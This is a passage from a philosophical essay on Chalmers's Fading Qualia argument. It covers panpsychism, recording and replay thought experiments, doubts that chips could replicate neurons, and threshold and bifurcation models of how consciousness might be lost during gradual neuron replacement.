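Some philosophers have nevertheless found panpsychism the least bad option. Schwitzgebel cites Philip Goff, who finds the idea of borderline consciousness unacceptable and embraces panpsychism instead. Goff imagines God turning Lot's wife into a pillar of salt, as in the biblical story, by adjusting one particle at a time. Goff argues that there can't be borderline cases along the way, because "conscious" does not work like "tall". "Tall" is vague because nobody has decided whether it starts at exactly six feet or six feet one inch, but Goff can find no similar range of exact meanings for "has an inner life".

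Goff thinks a sharp line is no better. It would require a basic law of nature so precise that the slightest adjustment to one particle could decide whether a large object was conscious. He compares this to discovering that blue balloons turn pink when they contain three kinds of elastic in exactly the right proportions and are inflated to exactly the right width. We would look for almost any other explanation before accepting that as a basic law. On this argument, Lot's wife and the pillar of salt are either both conscious or both not, and since Lot's wife is conscious, the pillar of salt is too.

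Goff aims this argument at philosophers who already hold that consciousness is non-physical. He thinks they must therefore accept that our concept of consciousness reveals its nature. A physicalist can deny this and say that the exact meanings exist but can't be discovered just by reflecting on the concept. Goff limits the argument to large objects and does not extend it to protons, because he sees nothing arbitrary in a law that requires at least four particles for consciousness.

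Michael Tye defends a form of panpsychism in a 2021 book. He starts from the same tension between how sharp consciousness seems and how gradual its physical basis is, and he resolves it by splitting consciousness into two parts. One part, which he writes as "consciousness*", is sharp, fundamental and present even in quarks, though quarks are not conscious. The other part is representation, since experiences are of something, and it can be vague. A person is conscious because consciousness* passes from the particles to brain states that represent things and stand ready to guide action. Rocks are not conscious because they have no such states.

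Tye therefore accepts something like the General Argument for consciousness*, but not for ordinary consciousness, and on his view the pillar of salt feels nothing. However, he admits that it can be vague whether a state stands ready to guide action. If consciousness* either passes to the whole or does not, there must still be an exact point in the series at which it stops passing, and this point looks as arbitrary as the one he wanted to avoid.

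Panpsychism also leaves a puzzle about how to count subjects. In his 2018 piece, Schwitzgebel imagines a series of cases in which a hundred humanoid robots are in contact with a central computer on a ship. At one end of the series, each robot is as independent as a person, and the computer only relays messages. At the other end, the robots are the limbs of a single mind. The number of subjects is a whole number, so by the reasoning about C(t), it can't change without jumping. If it never jumps, the single mind at the end is really a hundred minds. One could answer that a group mind existed all along. Schwitzgebel is more inclined to think that conscious subjects don't always come in countable units, though he says he can't fully grasp this idea.

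Even if panpsychism is true, we learn very little about Robot from it, because the pillar of salt would be conscious too. People want to know whether Robot has experiences anything like Dave's. Richness of experience comes in degrees, and small steps do not preserve the degree.

### Recordings in place of working parts

In the tests so far, the system's behaviour or internal activity changes. Mark Bishop devised a series in which neither changes. He uses Chalmers's own method to argue against the functionalist view that running the right program is enough for experience.

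Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, begins with a simple machine described by Alan Turing. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone puts on a brake, and a lamp lights at one of its three positions. A full description of the machine must cover what the wheel would do with the brake on and with it off. But suppose we know that the brake will stay off for seven ticks, starting from position 1. The wheel will then go through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, and a counter running from 1 to 7 can match it if we label counts 1, 4 and 7 "position 1", counts 2 and 5 "position 2", and counts 3 and 6 "position 3". Hilary Putnam had argued in 1988 that almost anything can serve as the counter, since even a rock passes through a series of different states.

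Bishop then imagines a robot, R1, whose program copies the fine-grained organisation of a conscious system. The robot looks at an unchanging red square and keeps reporting its colour. Bishop deletes the program branches that the robot does not take, one at a time, until only one path is left. The resulting robot, R2, runs through a fixed sequence. If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, some deletion must have dimmed the experience. But each deletion removes only something that was never going to happen, so Bishop concludes that R2 sees what R1 sees. Since a rock could match R2's sequence, a functionalist who accepts this conclusion must credit rocks with experience too.

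In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah gives a version of the story with parts instead of branches. He replaces components that respond to their inputs, one at a time, with components that merely follow a preset sequence, in effect a recording of what the working parts would have done. As long as the input is the expected one, every part does exactly what it would have done without the replacements.

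Chalmers has replied that this series does not preserve functional organisation, as his argument requires. Functional organisation includes how a system would respond to other inputs, and R2, a "wind-up" system, has lost all of that. The deletions plausibly destroy the system's beliefs little by little, so its experience can fade along with them without the system being mistaken about its experience. Chalmers gives the same answer about falling asleep.

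Bishop had anticipated part of this with a case in which damage to R1's camera link leaves an image of a red square permanently in its memory. R1 no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program runs as before on the same data, and Bishop thinks its experience would be unchanged, as when a human hallucinates red. Chalmers answers that such a robot is like a blind person, who has lost some input but whose thinking could still go differently. A humanoid that can only go through one prearranged sequence of brain states has lost much more, and he finds it most plausible that it is not conscious.

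Chalmers is clearly right about the definition of functional organisation, so Bishop's series is not a counterexample to organisational invariance. But Chalmers must then say that removing idle machinery can dim an experience even though everything that actually happens in the robot stays the same. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, an abstract for a talk meant to rebut Bishop, reports Bishop's view that this is incompatible with physicalism, because the two robots would differ in experience while differing only in what they would have done. That seems too strong, since deleting a branch requires altering the hardware or the stored program, so the robots do differ physically. It is still odd that this physical difference could affect the experience when it plays no part in the run.

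Mallah raises a harder case, in which recordings replace the visual parts of the brain while the parts that form beliefs about experience still work normally. Those parts receive their usual signals, so the subject still believes she sees vivid red. If the recordings support no visual experience, she is conscious but badly wrong about what she sees. Chalmers could say that her introspection no longer works properly because her beliefs are no longer connected to a functioning visual system. But he would then have to accept that introspection can fail without any fault in the parts of the brain that form those beliefs.

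Mallah also thinks that a committed opponent of functionalism can borrow Chalmers's reply and argue that if recordings can gradually destroy beliefs without changing behaviour, silicon chips could too. The chips preserve the whole functional organisation and the recordings don't, but that difference answers the objection only for people who already think that beliefs depend on functional organisation. The Fading Qualia Argument no longer works against anyone who thinks that beliefs also need neurons.

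In Mallah's own thought experiment, surgeons remove parts of the brain without replacing them and feed the remaining parts the signals they would have received. An intact brain thinks "23 plus 45 equals 68". With some of the parts for the second digit removed, what is left might be "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_", and nothing in the remaining brain registers a gap. As the surgeons continue, less and less of the person's consciousness remains, until there is no brain left. This is a better counterexample to the General Argument than falling asleep, because a person falling asleep can tell that she is getting drowsy, whereas this loss would go unnoticed however far it went.

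### The replay experiment

The neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) apply a version of the recording idea to a living brain in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* They revisit a 1981 story by Zuboff and ask what would happen if experimenters recorded all the action potentials (the electrical pulses by which neurons signal) in someone's brain and then played them back. In their thought experiment, a participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it. The experimenters then change her brain in three steps.

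1. Electrodes force every neuron to fire exactly as it did during the recording and override all other influences on it. The neurons are still connected, but they no longer cause one another to fire.
2. Light-sensitive molecules block the synapses, so that the neurons cannot influence one another at all. The electrodes keep the firing the same.
3. Surgeons cut out the visual cortex and move it away from the rest of the brain, again with the same firing. They could go on cutting until single neurons lay scattered about.

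The participant presses the button each time, because the replay also drives the neurons that move her hand. Anyone who thinks that the firing of neurons causes experience should say that she sees green at step 1. It is then hard to deny that she sees green at any later step, since blocking synapses that were already doing nothing, or moving neurons that no longer interact, doesn't change the firing. But if she sees green at every step, her brain is still conscious at the end of the series, when it is in scattered pieces.

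Gidon and colleagues judge that several leading theories do not rule this out, including global workspace theory, which holds that consciousness depends on broadcasting information widely across the brain. Theories that tie consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field imply that it may change at step 3, when surgery alters the field. Integrated information theory implies that consciousness is lost at step 1, because the theory requires neurons to affect one another. Chalmers's reply to Bishop also suggests a loss at step 1, because a brain under replay can no longer respond to anything new.

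Gidon and colleagues see a difficulty for anyone who stops at step 1. If we replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would still pump blood even though its cells no longer triggered one another, so why should brains be different? One possible answer is that pumping is just the movement of blood, which the replay produces, whereas nobody knows whether experience depends only on neurons firing or also on what makes them fire, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

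Unlike Bishop's robots, the replay has a gradual version that begins with existing technology. Implants in the visual cortex let some blind people see shapes or colours, and engineers would like to add more electrodes. Gidon and colleagues point out that, if experience requires neurons to affect one another, an implant can usefully drive only so much of the brain. Beyond that limit, the patient would see slightly less with each added electrode. But if the rest of the brain still received the right signals, the patient would presumably report that the picture was getting better.

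## Can neurons be replaced one by one without changing what the brain does?

The replay experiment keeps the brain's tissue but removes the causal links between neurons, while Chalmers's replacement series does the reverse. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, draw this contrast and remark that Pylyshyn's chips preserve the neurons' interactions "by definition". But a definition doesn't guarantee that such chips could exist, and several philosophers now doubt that silicon could do everything a neuron does. If they are right, no series leads from Dave to Robot, so there is no intermediate Joe who could be mistaken about what he feels.

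### What a chip would have to copy

Real neurons do much more than a simple model of them includes. In that model, a neuron adds up the signals arriving at its synapses (the junctions between neurons) and sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, if the total is high enough. A chip could easily do both.

Matching a neuron's timing would be hard enough. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, point out that a signal's speed depends on the lengths of the neuron's branches, and that small differences in timing can have big consequences later. The neuron's membrane also has tens of thousands of ion channels, the pores that control its spikes, and these respond in different ways to different chemicals. Many changes build up inside a neuron without immediately affecting its firing, so a chip that matched every spike at first might still go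 wrong later.

Some signals bypass the synapses. Nitric oxide drifts through cell membranes and acts on structures inside, and gap junctions connect some neurons directly, so many kinds of molecules can flow between them. This complicates Chalmers's plan to remove the chemistry inside each block of chips. A chip in the middle of a block may have to affect living neurons well outside the block, because nitric oxide from the neuron it replaced would have drifted that far. Chips at the edge could in principle release whatever would have crossed the boundary, but they would first have to calculate how it would have spread through the tissue the block replaced.

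Large groups of neurons also produce rhythmic electrical activity, which electrodes on the scalp pick up as brain waves. Godfrey-Smith (2023) writes in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that these rhythms depend largely on ion movements too weak to trigger a spike. Chips that copied every spike could therefore still fail to reproduce the rhythms.

A chip that replaced a neuron for more than a moment would also have to imitate the effects of glial cells, metabolism, and the neuron's own growth and upkeep. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, cites evidence that astrocytes, one kind of glial cell, regulate synapses and directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, such as the startle response. Neurons can't survive without glia. Neurons also adjust their own activity to keep it within a workable range, and they depend on growth factors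 from their surroundings, so those grown in a dish develop unusual sets of receptors.

It is unclear which parts of the brain the surgeon should replace. A single branch of a neuron can fire and release transmitter locally with little effect on the rest of the cell, so one neuron may contain several working units. In *Signaling in the Brain* (2014), Cao asks whether the brain's functional units might be synapses or glial cells rather than neurons. Chalmers can accept any of these answers, since he already counts glial cells as components. But each added component makes the replacement harder to build, and Pober and Schwitzgebel conclude that only another biological neuron could probably do everything a neuron does.

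### Can the function be separated from the material?

Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with very different physical make-up share psychological states. Cao thinks this much less likely, because what a thing has to do limits what it can be made of. For example, the brain's greyish-pink colour is not one of its functional properties, but plausibly no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, a green functional duplicate would be naturally impossible.

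Philosophers usually illustrate multiple realizability with things that have one clear job. A corkscrew can be made of many materials because it only has to pull corks. Cao argues that evolution has, by contrast, left the brain's functions intertwined. ATP, for instance, supplies cells with energy, but neurons and astrocytes also use it as a signal. A battery-powered chip would not need ATP for energy, but it would still have to release ATP at the right moments to signal to neighbouring cells. Cao doubts that whole minds can be copied in other materials, but she is agnostic or even optimistic about copying narrow abilities, since far fewer properties matter for those.

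Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), reaches a similar conclusion from the physics of cells. Water molecules hit each larger molecule in a cell trillions of times per second, and the cell works by nudging this random movement in useful directions. Living cells also change through their own activity, whereas engineers design computer parts to change as little as possible. Unlike Searle, who objects that computers only simulate thinking, Godfrey-Smith accepts that a computer can really perceive and learn, in a broad sense. But he thinks it does so differently from a living thing, and he counts the differences as functional ones.

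Godfrey-Smith rejects the series of replacements as Chalmers describes it. As chips replace neurons, small differences accumulate inside the system and in its behaviour, and he sees "no reason to believe that experience is unaffected".

This is a good objection to the claim that the series consists of exact isomorphs, but it weakens the argument about Joe less. Suppose Joe answers a few milliseconds later than Dave and lifts his arm a millimetre higher. If he can still tell all the shades apart, and still insists after careful thought that the uniforms are vivid, he is about as badly mistaken as before. The introspection premise applies to any rational, attentive subject, whether or not he is an exact copy of someone else. The puzzle would disappear only if the differences changed Joe's judgements, so that he confused some shades or complained that the colours looked dull. A difference of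 milliseconds doesn't imply such changes, though Godfrey-Smith may well expect them, since he thinks the final system would be quite different from the original.

### Must there be a silicon isomorph?

In 1995, Chalmers answered some simpler versions of the objection, such as that surgeons may never manage the operation or that the skull may not have enough room for the chips. He regards these obstacles as technical, with no clear bearing on the principle. Cao's obstacles may be more than technical. She points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, and a brain has to respond in time to catch a ball. A chip that could copy a neuron given unlimited time and space might be naturally impossible in the time and space available.

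Chalmers can reply that even this does not refute organisational invariance, since the principle is only a conditional, and Cao agrees that her position is compatible with it. But this defence makes the principle much less interesting. If only a brain can be an isomorph of a brain, the principle implies little more than that two brains working in the same way have the same experiences, which most people already believed.

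Chalmers adds that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those. A critic can reply that the principle holds for every isomorph but that there are very few isomorphs. The series also has to start from a system we know is conscious. Replacing silicon chips with chips made of another semiconductor would be easier than replacing neurons, but we would learn nothing about consciousness from it unless we already knew that the silicon system was conscious.

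The safest examples are therefore small changes to a living brain. In *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026) use a version of Haugeland's demon who carries impulses between a Chinese speaker's neurons in place of the neurotransmitters. They think that functionalists and their biological opponents would probably agree that the speaker still understands Chinese. But neurotransmitters also start slow chemical changes inside the receiving cell, which a demon who only carried impulses would leave out.

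Schilling and Krauss (2026), in *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, point out that sensory implants and motor prostheses already work together with living neurons, and that there is no sign that these devices disrupt experience. Schilling and Krauss think this makes it harder to believe that biological matter is uniquely necessary for consciousness. The evidence is relevant but modest, since an artificial limb or sense organ can work well without copying any of the brain processes that produce experience. They also describe researchers who simulated a fruit fly's neural wiring in a virtual body, which then groomed itself and looked for food. This shows that a map of the wiring captures a good deal of what a fly's brain does, though the map may still leave out something important.

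### Is a close approximation good enough?

Chalmers also has a reply that doesn't require exact duplicates. As Godfrey-Smith reports, he argued in *The Conscious Mind* that for copying our cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Brains are noisy, so the same operation can have slightly different results each time. A substitute only has to stay within that range of results, because then it does only what the original might have done.

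Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons are changed by their own activity and never respond to the "same" stimulus in the same way twice. These effects compound over time, so comparing a neuron with its replacement on a single operation misses them. He regards noise as another functional difference between living and artificial systems, not as a reason to accept a less exact replacement.

Even if every replacement stays within its neuron's normal range, small deviations can add up. Suppose a signal passes through 100 neurons in a row, each taking 1 millisecond on average, give or take 0.1. If the variations are independent, they largely cancel out, and the signal takes 100 milliseconds in total, give or take about 1 (0.1 × √100). If each neuron is then replaced with a chip that always takes 1.1 milliseconds, every chip is within its neuron's normal range, but the signal takes 110 milliseconds.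 The original neurons would almost never take that long.

So the chips have to match the whole pattern of variation, including the average and how it shifts with use. This is harder, but because of noise it is still easier than exact copying. If Dave's own brain could start twice from the same state, the two runs would soon differ. A difference between Joe's history and Dave's is therefore not by itself evidence that they function differently. The test is whether Dave's brain could easily have had Joe's history. Godfrey-Smith's point about learning shows that this is hard to achieve, but not that it is impossible for an artificial device.

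### How much detail counts?

Chalmers's definition requires a level of organisation fine enough to determine how the system would behave. But Godfrey-Smith points out that we can also describe behaviour in more or less detail. We could say "she says hello" or "she says hello 312 milliseconds after the door opens". The definition therefore doesn't settle how closely the chips must match the neurons.

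If it is enough to match a coarse description of the brain's activity, such as which neurons fire in each tenth of a second, chips could probably do it. But Dave and Robot would then differ in many ways that the description leaves out, and consciousness might depend on one of them. A description that includes every ion and diffusing molecule leaves out much less, but probably only another brain could match it.

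A supporter of the argument needs a level in between, fine enough to determine what Joe thinks and says about his experience but coarse enough to ignore details that vary in a healthy brain. Chalmers notes that the brain's molecules are constantly changing while its functional properties stay fairly robust. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares living systems to a tornado that keeps its spiral shape while everything in it moves. Chirimuuta thinks the important patterns in a brain may likewise show up only at a middle level, above single cells and even small circuits. Cao is less sure that there are middle-level descriptions that other materials could satisfy.

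Everyday life gives some support to the middle level. The caffeine in a cup of coffee blocks some of the brain's adenosine receptors without making the drinker unconscious. But even if a brain tolerates each such change separately, it might not tolerate all of them together. Assuming that it would is the same mistake as in the heap argument.

A description of what neurons do can also leave out part of their functional organisation. Gidon and colleagues simulated a tiny visual system with five cortical neurons and two input nodes. They recorded its response to green light, then attached a device that injects current whenever a neuron departs from the recording. When they showed the system green light again, the device injected nothing, because the neurons already matched the recording. Yet with the device switched on, the neurons could not have done anything else. Like Bishop's deletions,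 the device had changed the system's functional organisation without changing its activity. Gidon and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that computation explains consciousness. In the replacement series, the surgeon could not work out how to build the chips just from a recording of everything Dave's neurons do at the basketball game.

### Which biological details might matter?

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* puts the burden of proof on the critics. If a biological structure matters to consciousness, they should identify it, and the copy should then include it. The demand is reasonable, but including the structure might make a silicon copy impossible.

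Godfrey-Smith conjectures that felt experience depends on the combination of large-scale brain rhythms with point-to-point signals between neurons. He describes an experiment in which researchers showed flies two objects flickering at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object, but the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive. One of the fly brain's own large-scale rhythms, at 20 to 30 cycles per second, then synchronized with the smaller object's flicker.

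Block suggests instead that the constant conversion between electrical and chemical signals may matter. He wonders why flickering electric lights don't obviously affect people's experience if the brain's rhythms matter so much. Godfrey-Smith, in turn, doesn't see how switching between electricity and chemistry would help to explain experience. Also, the fly experiment measures attention, and an engineer could presumably build rhythms into a machine. So neither proposal gives us much reason yet to think that experience requires living tissue.

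Others tie consciousness to life. Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on properties of living material. Wang Huaping (2026) argues that it depends on energy-dissipating processes in a particular physical system, so copying the system's structure can't transfer consciousness. Bekkers and Ciaunica argue in the *Unplugging* paper that a living, self-maintaining body is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject, and that AI is at best a functional mimic.

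These views do not by themselves rule out the replacement series. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel separates biological naturalists who think computers will never match certain biological capacities from those who think a computer could match them, at least in broad outline, without being conscious. He reads Godfrey-Smith as holding the first view, Searle as holding the second, and Block as exploring both. Anyone who thinks chips could do the neurons' work without supporting consciousness still has to explain what happens to Joe's consciousness as his neurons are replaced.

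Block replies that the argument begs the question, because experience may change even if behaviour stays exactly the same. This objection is fair against anyone who infers unchanged experience directly from unchanged behaviour, but less fair to Chalmers, who assumes that experience does change and then argues that the result is implausible.

Gao (2026) reverses the series in *Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism*, imagining biological neurons gradually replacing the parts of a silicon system, and uses the case to question whether preserving functional organisation is enough for mind uploading. The reverse series faces the same practical doubt, because a neuron that changes every time it fires would be a poor substitute for a chip designed to stay the same.

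### What follows for computers and AI

Even if the Fading Qualia Argument is sound, it covers only systems that share a conscious being's organisation. A large language model does not share the organisation of anyone's brain, however well it talks. The argument's success or failure therefore gives us no reason to think that the model is or isn't conscious.

A detailed simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer is a harder case than the replacement series, in which each neuron gets its own chip and the chips affect one another directly. An ordinary processor instead updates the simulated neurons under central control. A reader of Mogensen's paper suggests in an online comment that such a simulation may not be isomorphic to a brain, since real neurons respond to local signals without a central controller. Chalmers would presumably answer that the man who updates the slips of paper one at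 a time is also a central controller.

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that digital computation can only simulate consciousness, because symbolic computation is not an intrinsic physical process. In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz (2026) distinguishes simulating a brain from duplicating it. This distinction matters more now that neuromorphic computers have artificial neurons and synapses in their hardware.

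Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious AI would need new hardware, with large-scale patterns of activity physically like those in brains. The AI might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as an animal. In 2016 he argued only that there is no reason to expect experience like ours in the usual kinds of AI system, and he left open whether they might have experience of some other kind.

Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that silicon probably can't duplicate a human brain, but they deny that this tells us much about minds unlike ours. They estimate that the observable universe contains at least a thousand species capable of complex communication and cooperation over its whole history, and they regard this estimate as very conservative. They argue that these species probably differ in their basic chemistry, and that it would be a suspicious stroke of luck if only those with our chemistry were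 conscious. Block, by contrast, holds that we can justifiably attribute consciousness to other beings only on the basis of their similarity to humans at the right level of detail.

The argument from alien species does not depend on replacing neurons, but the aliens in it are alive. Someone who thinks consciousness requires life, though not carbon or water in particular, can accept the argument and still deny that a computer could be conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computers. Pober would assume that present-day chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept consciousness in unfamiliar materials, we need a specific reason to exclude silicon.

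## Could consciousness stop at a single step?

Suppose that engineers can build the chips after all. Someone who still thinks that Robot feels nothing has to say when the experience disappears, and the simplest answer is that it all disappears at a single replacement. Every system before that replacement sees bright red and has a throbbing headache, and every system after it feels nothing. This answer is attractive because it means that no conscious system in the series is badly wrong about its own experience.

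Chalmers objected that a sudden stop would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature, and that the point where consciousness stopped would be arbitrary. He also argued that if replacing one neuron with a chip could end experience, a surgeon could turn experience on and off by switching between the two.

### Blinking and arbitrary stopping points

The blinking is probably the least troubling of these. Mogensen cites work by VanRullen and by Herzog and colleagues suggesting that ordinary experience may consist of separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, everyone's experience already stops and restarts throughout the day, and we don't notice because we experience nothing during the gaps. The hypothesis is unproven, but it is serious enough that we can't dismiss unnoticed blinking as absurd.

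Longer gaps in experience would be odder. If the surgeon left the chip connected for ten minutes of the basketball game, the patient's brain would go on forming memories as usual. When her experience returned, she would remember ten minutes of noise and colour that she never experienced. But Chalmers's introspection premise doesn't cover this mistake about her past, because it concerns what a subject is experiencing now.

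The charge of arbitrariness applies to gradual fading as well as to a sudden stop. The two differ only in how much experience disappears at the step where consciousness ends. If every system either has experience or doesn't, then even experience that fades gradually must end with a particular replacement, perhaps that of the 93,406,118,552nd neuron, and there is no obvious reason why it should end there rather than one neuron earlier or later.

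A number that looks arbitrary can also stop looking arbitrary once someone explains it. The behaviour of water molecules, for example, explains why water at sea level boils at 100 degrees and not at 90. So whether a sudden loss of experience would seem arbitrary depends largely on whether anything could explain it, or whether it would have to be a brute law.

### Thresholds in ordinary physics

One objection is that in nonlinear systems, a tiny change in one quantity can produce a huge change in another. Chalmers replies in a footnote that the dependence is still continuous, so there are intermediate cases. If replacing one neuron took Dave's experience from 90 to 10 on a scale of 100, then under a continuous law, replacing some part of that neuron would take it to 50, and the system with the part-replaced neuron would be another Joe. A very steep drop is therefore a fast kind of fading.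 Chalmers adds that such steep dependencies generally come from many gentler ones acting together, and that "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity".

In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides thinks this is false and offers two counterexamples. One is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. A photon's energy depends smoothly on its frequency, but the photon can free an electron only if that energy is above a threshold. An electron in sodium needs about 2.3 electronvolts to escape, so a photon carrying 2.4 electronvolts may free one, but a photon carrying 2.2 can't.

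An electron either escapes or it doesn't, but the underlying quantities change smoothly. A freed electron keeps the leftover energy, which is at most 0.1 electronvolts for a photon of 2.4 electronvolts and at most 0.01 for a photon of 2.31. Quantum theory also gives only a probability of escape, which varies smoothly with the frequency. The electron's escape is therefore more like the last faint experience disappearing, which Chalmers allows, than like vivid experience vanishing.

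The other example is better. A delicate vase hangs from a rope, and someone cuts the rope one fibre, or even one molecule, at a time. At some point the rope fails and the vase smashes on the floor.

Pradhan and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Introduction to Critical Phenomena through the Fiber Bundle Model of Fracture*, explain a standard model of such failures. A large number of parallel fibres share a load equally, and each one breaks if its share exceeds its strength. In the simplest version, the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When weak fibres break, the others have to carry more, so more of them break, and so on. Let σ be the load per original fibre and n the fraction of fibres still intact. Each intact fibre carries σ/n, and a fraction σ/n of all the fibres is too weak for that, so after the next round

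n(next) = 1 − σ/n

The breaking stops when n no longer changes, which means that n² − n + σ = 0. The stable solution is

n = 1/2 + √(1/4 − σ)

With a load of 0.24, 60% of the fibres survive, and with 0.25, half of them do. With 0.26 there is no solution and every fibre breaks. (Cutting fibres has the same effect as adding weight, since it leaves fewer fibres to carry the vase.)

The collapse takes time, though. After five rounds, 58% of the fibres are intact under the load of 0.25 and 54% under 0.26. The gap then widens, and the second bundle fails completely only in the fourteenth round. Chalmers is therefore right about the bundle's state after any given number of rounds, because that state depends continuously on the load. But Aides is right about the final state, which can change abruptly when the load changes only slightly.

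Neither example involves a discontinuity in a basic law. The critical load of 1/4 follows from the strengths of the fibres and the way they share the weight. The examples help someone who thinks that experience is a biological process, because such a process could have the same ordinary kind of threshold. They help less if, as Chalmers holds, basic laws connect experience with the physical world, because nothing more basic would explain a jump in one of those laws.

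Aides also asks why the laws of physics should be any guide to experience, when Chalmers himself says nobody could predict consciousness from physics. The smoothness of the known laws gives us some reason to expect a law about experience to be smooth too, but the question is fair, because the inference is from one kind of law to a very different kind.

### An equation with a cliff

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, use the point about final states to object to Chalmers. They accept that a system governed by continuous equations never jumps from one moment to the next. But they argue that we often care more about its stable states, where it spends most of its time after short transitions. An infinitesimal change in the underlying conditions can abolish a stable state, and they think Chalmers overlooks this.

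In their example, as Mogensen reports it, H measures how vivid someone's experience is, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain. Vividness changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

When L is negative, the LH term pulls vividness down. The H³ term makes vividness reinforce itself, and the H⁵ term stops it from growing without limit. Vividness is steady when the right-hand side is zero:

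H(L + H² − H⁴) = 0

So either H = 0, or H⁴ − H² − L = 0. The second equation is a quadratic in H², with the solutions

H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2

If L is −0.2, for example, the steady values are 0, 0.53 and 0.85. A system at 0.6 drifts up to 0.85 and one at 0.4 drifts down to 0, so 0 and 0.85 are stable and 0.53 is a tipping point between them. As L falls, the tipping point and the upper stable value move closer together until they meet at L = −1/4, where H² = 1/2 and H is about 0.71. Below that, 1 + 4L is negative and has no real square root, so the only steady value is H = 0, and vividness falls towards 0 from any starting level.

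A count of neurons cannot be negative, so L must be a rescaled version of the count. Suppose that L falls evenly from 0, when Dave has all his neurons, to −0.5, when he has none. If vividness has time to settle after each replacement, the series looks like this.

| Neurons replaced | L | Vividness H |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | −0.10 | 0.94 |
| 40% | −0.20 | 0.85 |
| 48% | −0.24 | 0.77 |
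| 50% | −0.25 | 0.71 |
| 52% | −0.26 | 0 |

The rope behaves the same way. If we replace the load σ with −L in the formula for the fraction of surviving fibres, we get the formula for the upper value of H².

This is a clever way around Chalmers's argument. No settled system has a vividness between 0 and 0.71, so no conscious person is more than mildly wrong about how vivid their experience is. But the equation is continuous, so the loss of consciousness does not require a brute discontinuity.

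The blinking largely disappears too. Between L = −1/4 and L = 0 there are two stable states, and the system's history determines which one it is in. *Combinations of Bifurcations*, a university course page, works through the same equation with x for H and r for L. It raises r from −0.5 to −0.01 and then to 0.5, then lowers it back to −0.01. The first time r is −0.01, x is about 0.04, and the second time x is close to 1. *Subcritical Pitchfork Bifurcation*, another teaching page, describes such changes as irreversible. So if Dave lost consciousness just after the halfway point, giving him back the last neuron he lost would not restore it, and on the scale in the table he would need all his neurons back.

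But then two patients could have the same neurons and the same chips in the same places, with silicon making up 40% of each brain, and yet one could have a vividness of 0.85 while the other feels nothing. The first started as Dave. The second started as Robot, and surgeons have been giving her neurons. The two function identically, so any physical difference between them would have no effect on how either brain works.

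### Mogensen's objections to the equation

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this one. They say only that we should not assume otherwise. Many equations produce no sudden drop. Under dH/dt = L − H, for example, vividness would settle at L and fade smoothly as L decreased.

He also points out that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0, and that we can't say how quickly without further assumptions. The stability of a state changes abruptly, but stability is arguably not a magnitude, so this does not conflict with Chalmers's claim that magnitudes depend continuously on one another. Counting only stable states as conscious would not help either, because someone whose vividness is 0.4 for a moment is having an experience at that moment, even if it can't last.

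The question of speed matters a good deal. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016) describes how a system that has just crossed a threshold of this type lingers in a bottleneck before it falls. Suppose that Dave has 10^11 neurons and the surgeons stop as soon as they cross the line. L is then below −1/4 by at most 5 × 10^-12, and vividness stays close to 0.71 for at least 700,000 units of time. Once it has slipped to 0.6, it needs only about 15 more units to reach 0.1. (Random noise in a real brain would shorten the wait.)

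If a unit of time is a millisecond, Dave spends about twelve minutes near 0.71 and then loses nearly everything in 15 milliseconds. That is too short for anyone to reflect attentively on their experience, so it hardly threatens the introspection premise. If a unit is an hour, he stays near 0.71 for about eighty years and then spends fifteen hours becoming more and more wrong about what he sees. Mogensen's objection is therefore strong against a slow fall but rather weak against a fast one, and we can't tell from the equation alone which to expect.

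### What happens if the chips keep working?

A deeper difficulty is that the replacement series keeps the brain's functioning fixed. If L counts every working unit, whether neuron or chip, then L never changes, vividness stays at 1, and Robot's experience is as vivid as Dave's. Vividness drops only if L counts living neurons alone.

Neurons excite one another, so activity in a living brain reinforces itself. Chips would excite their neighbours in the same way, so any self-reinforcing pattern of firing would continue in Joe at full strength. If H measured such a pattern, H would not fall, just as the vase would not fall if someone replaced each fibre of the rope with a nylon thread of the same strength. H therefore has to measure something that chips fail to support even though they do everything else that neurons do, and the equation does not indicate what that could be.

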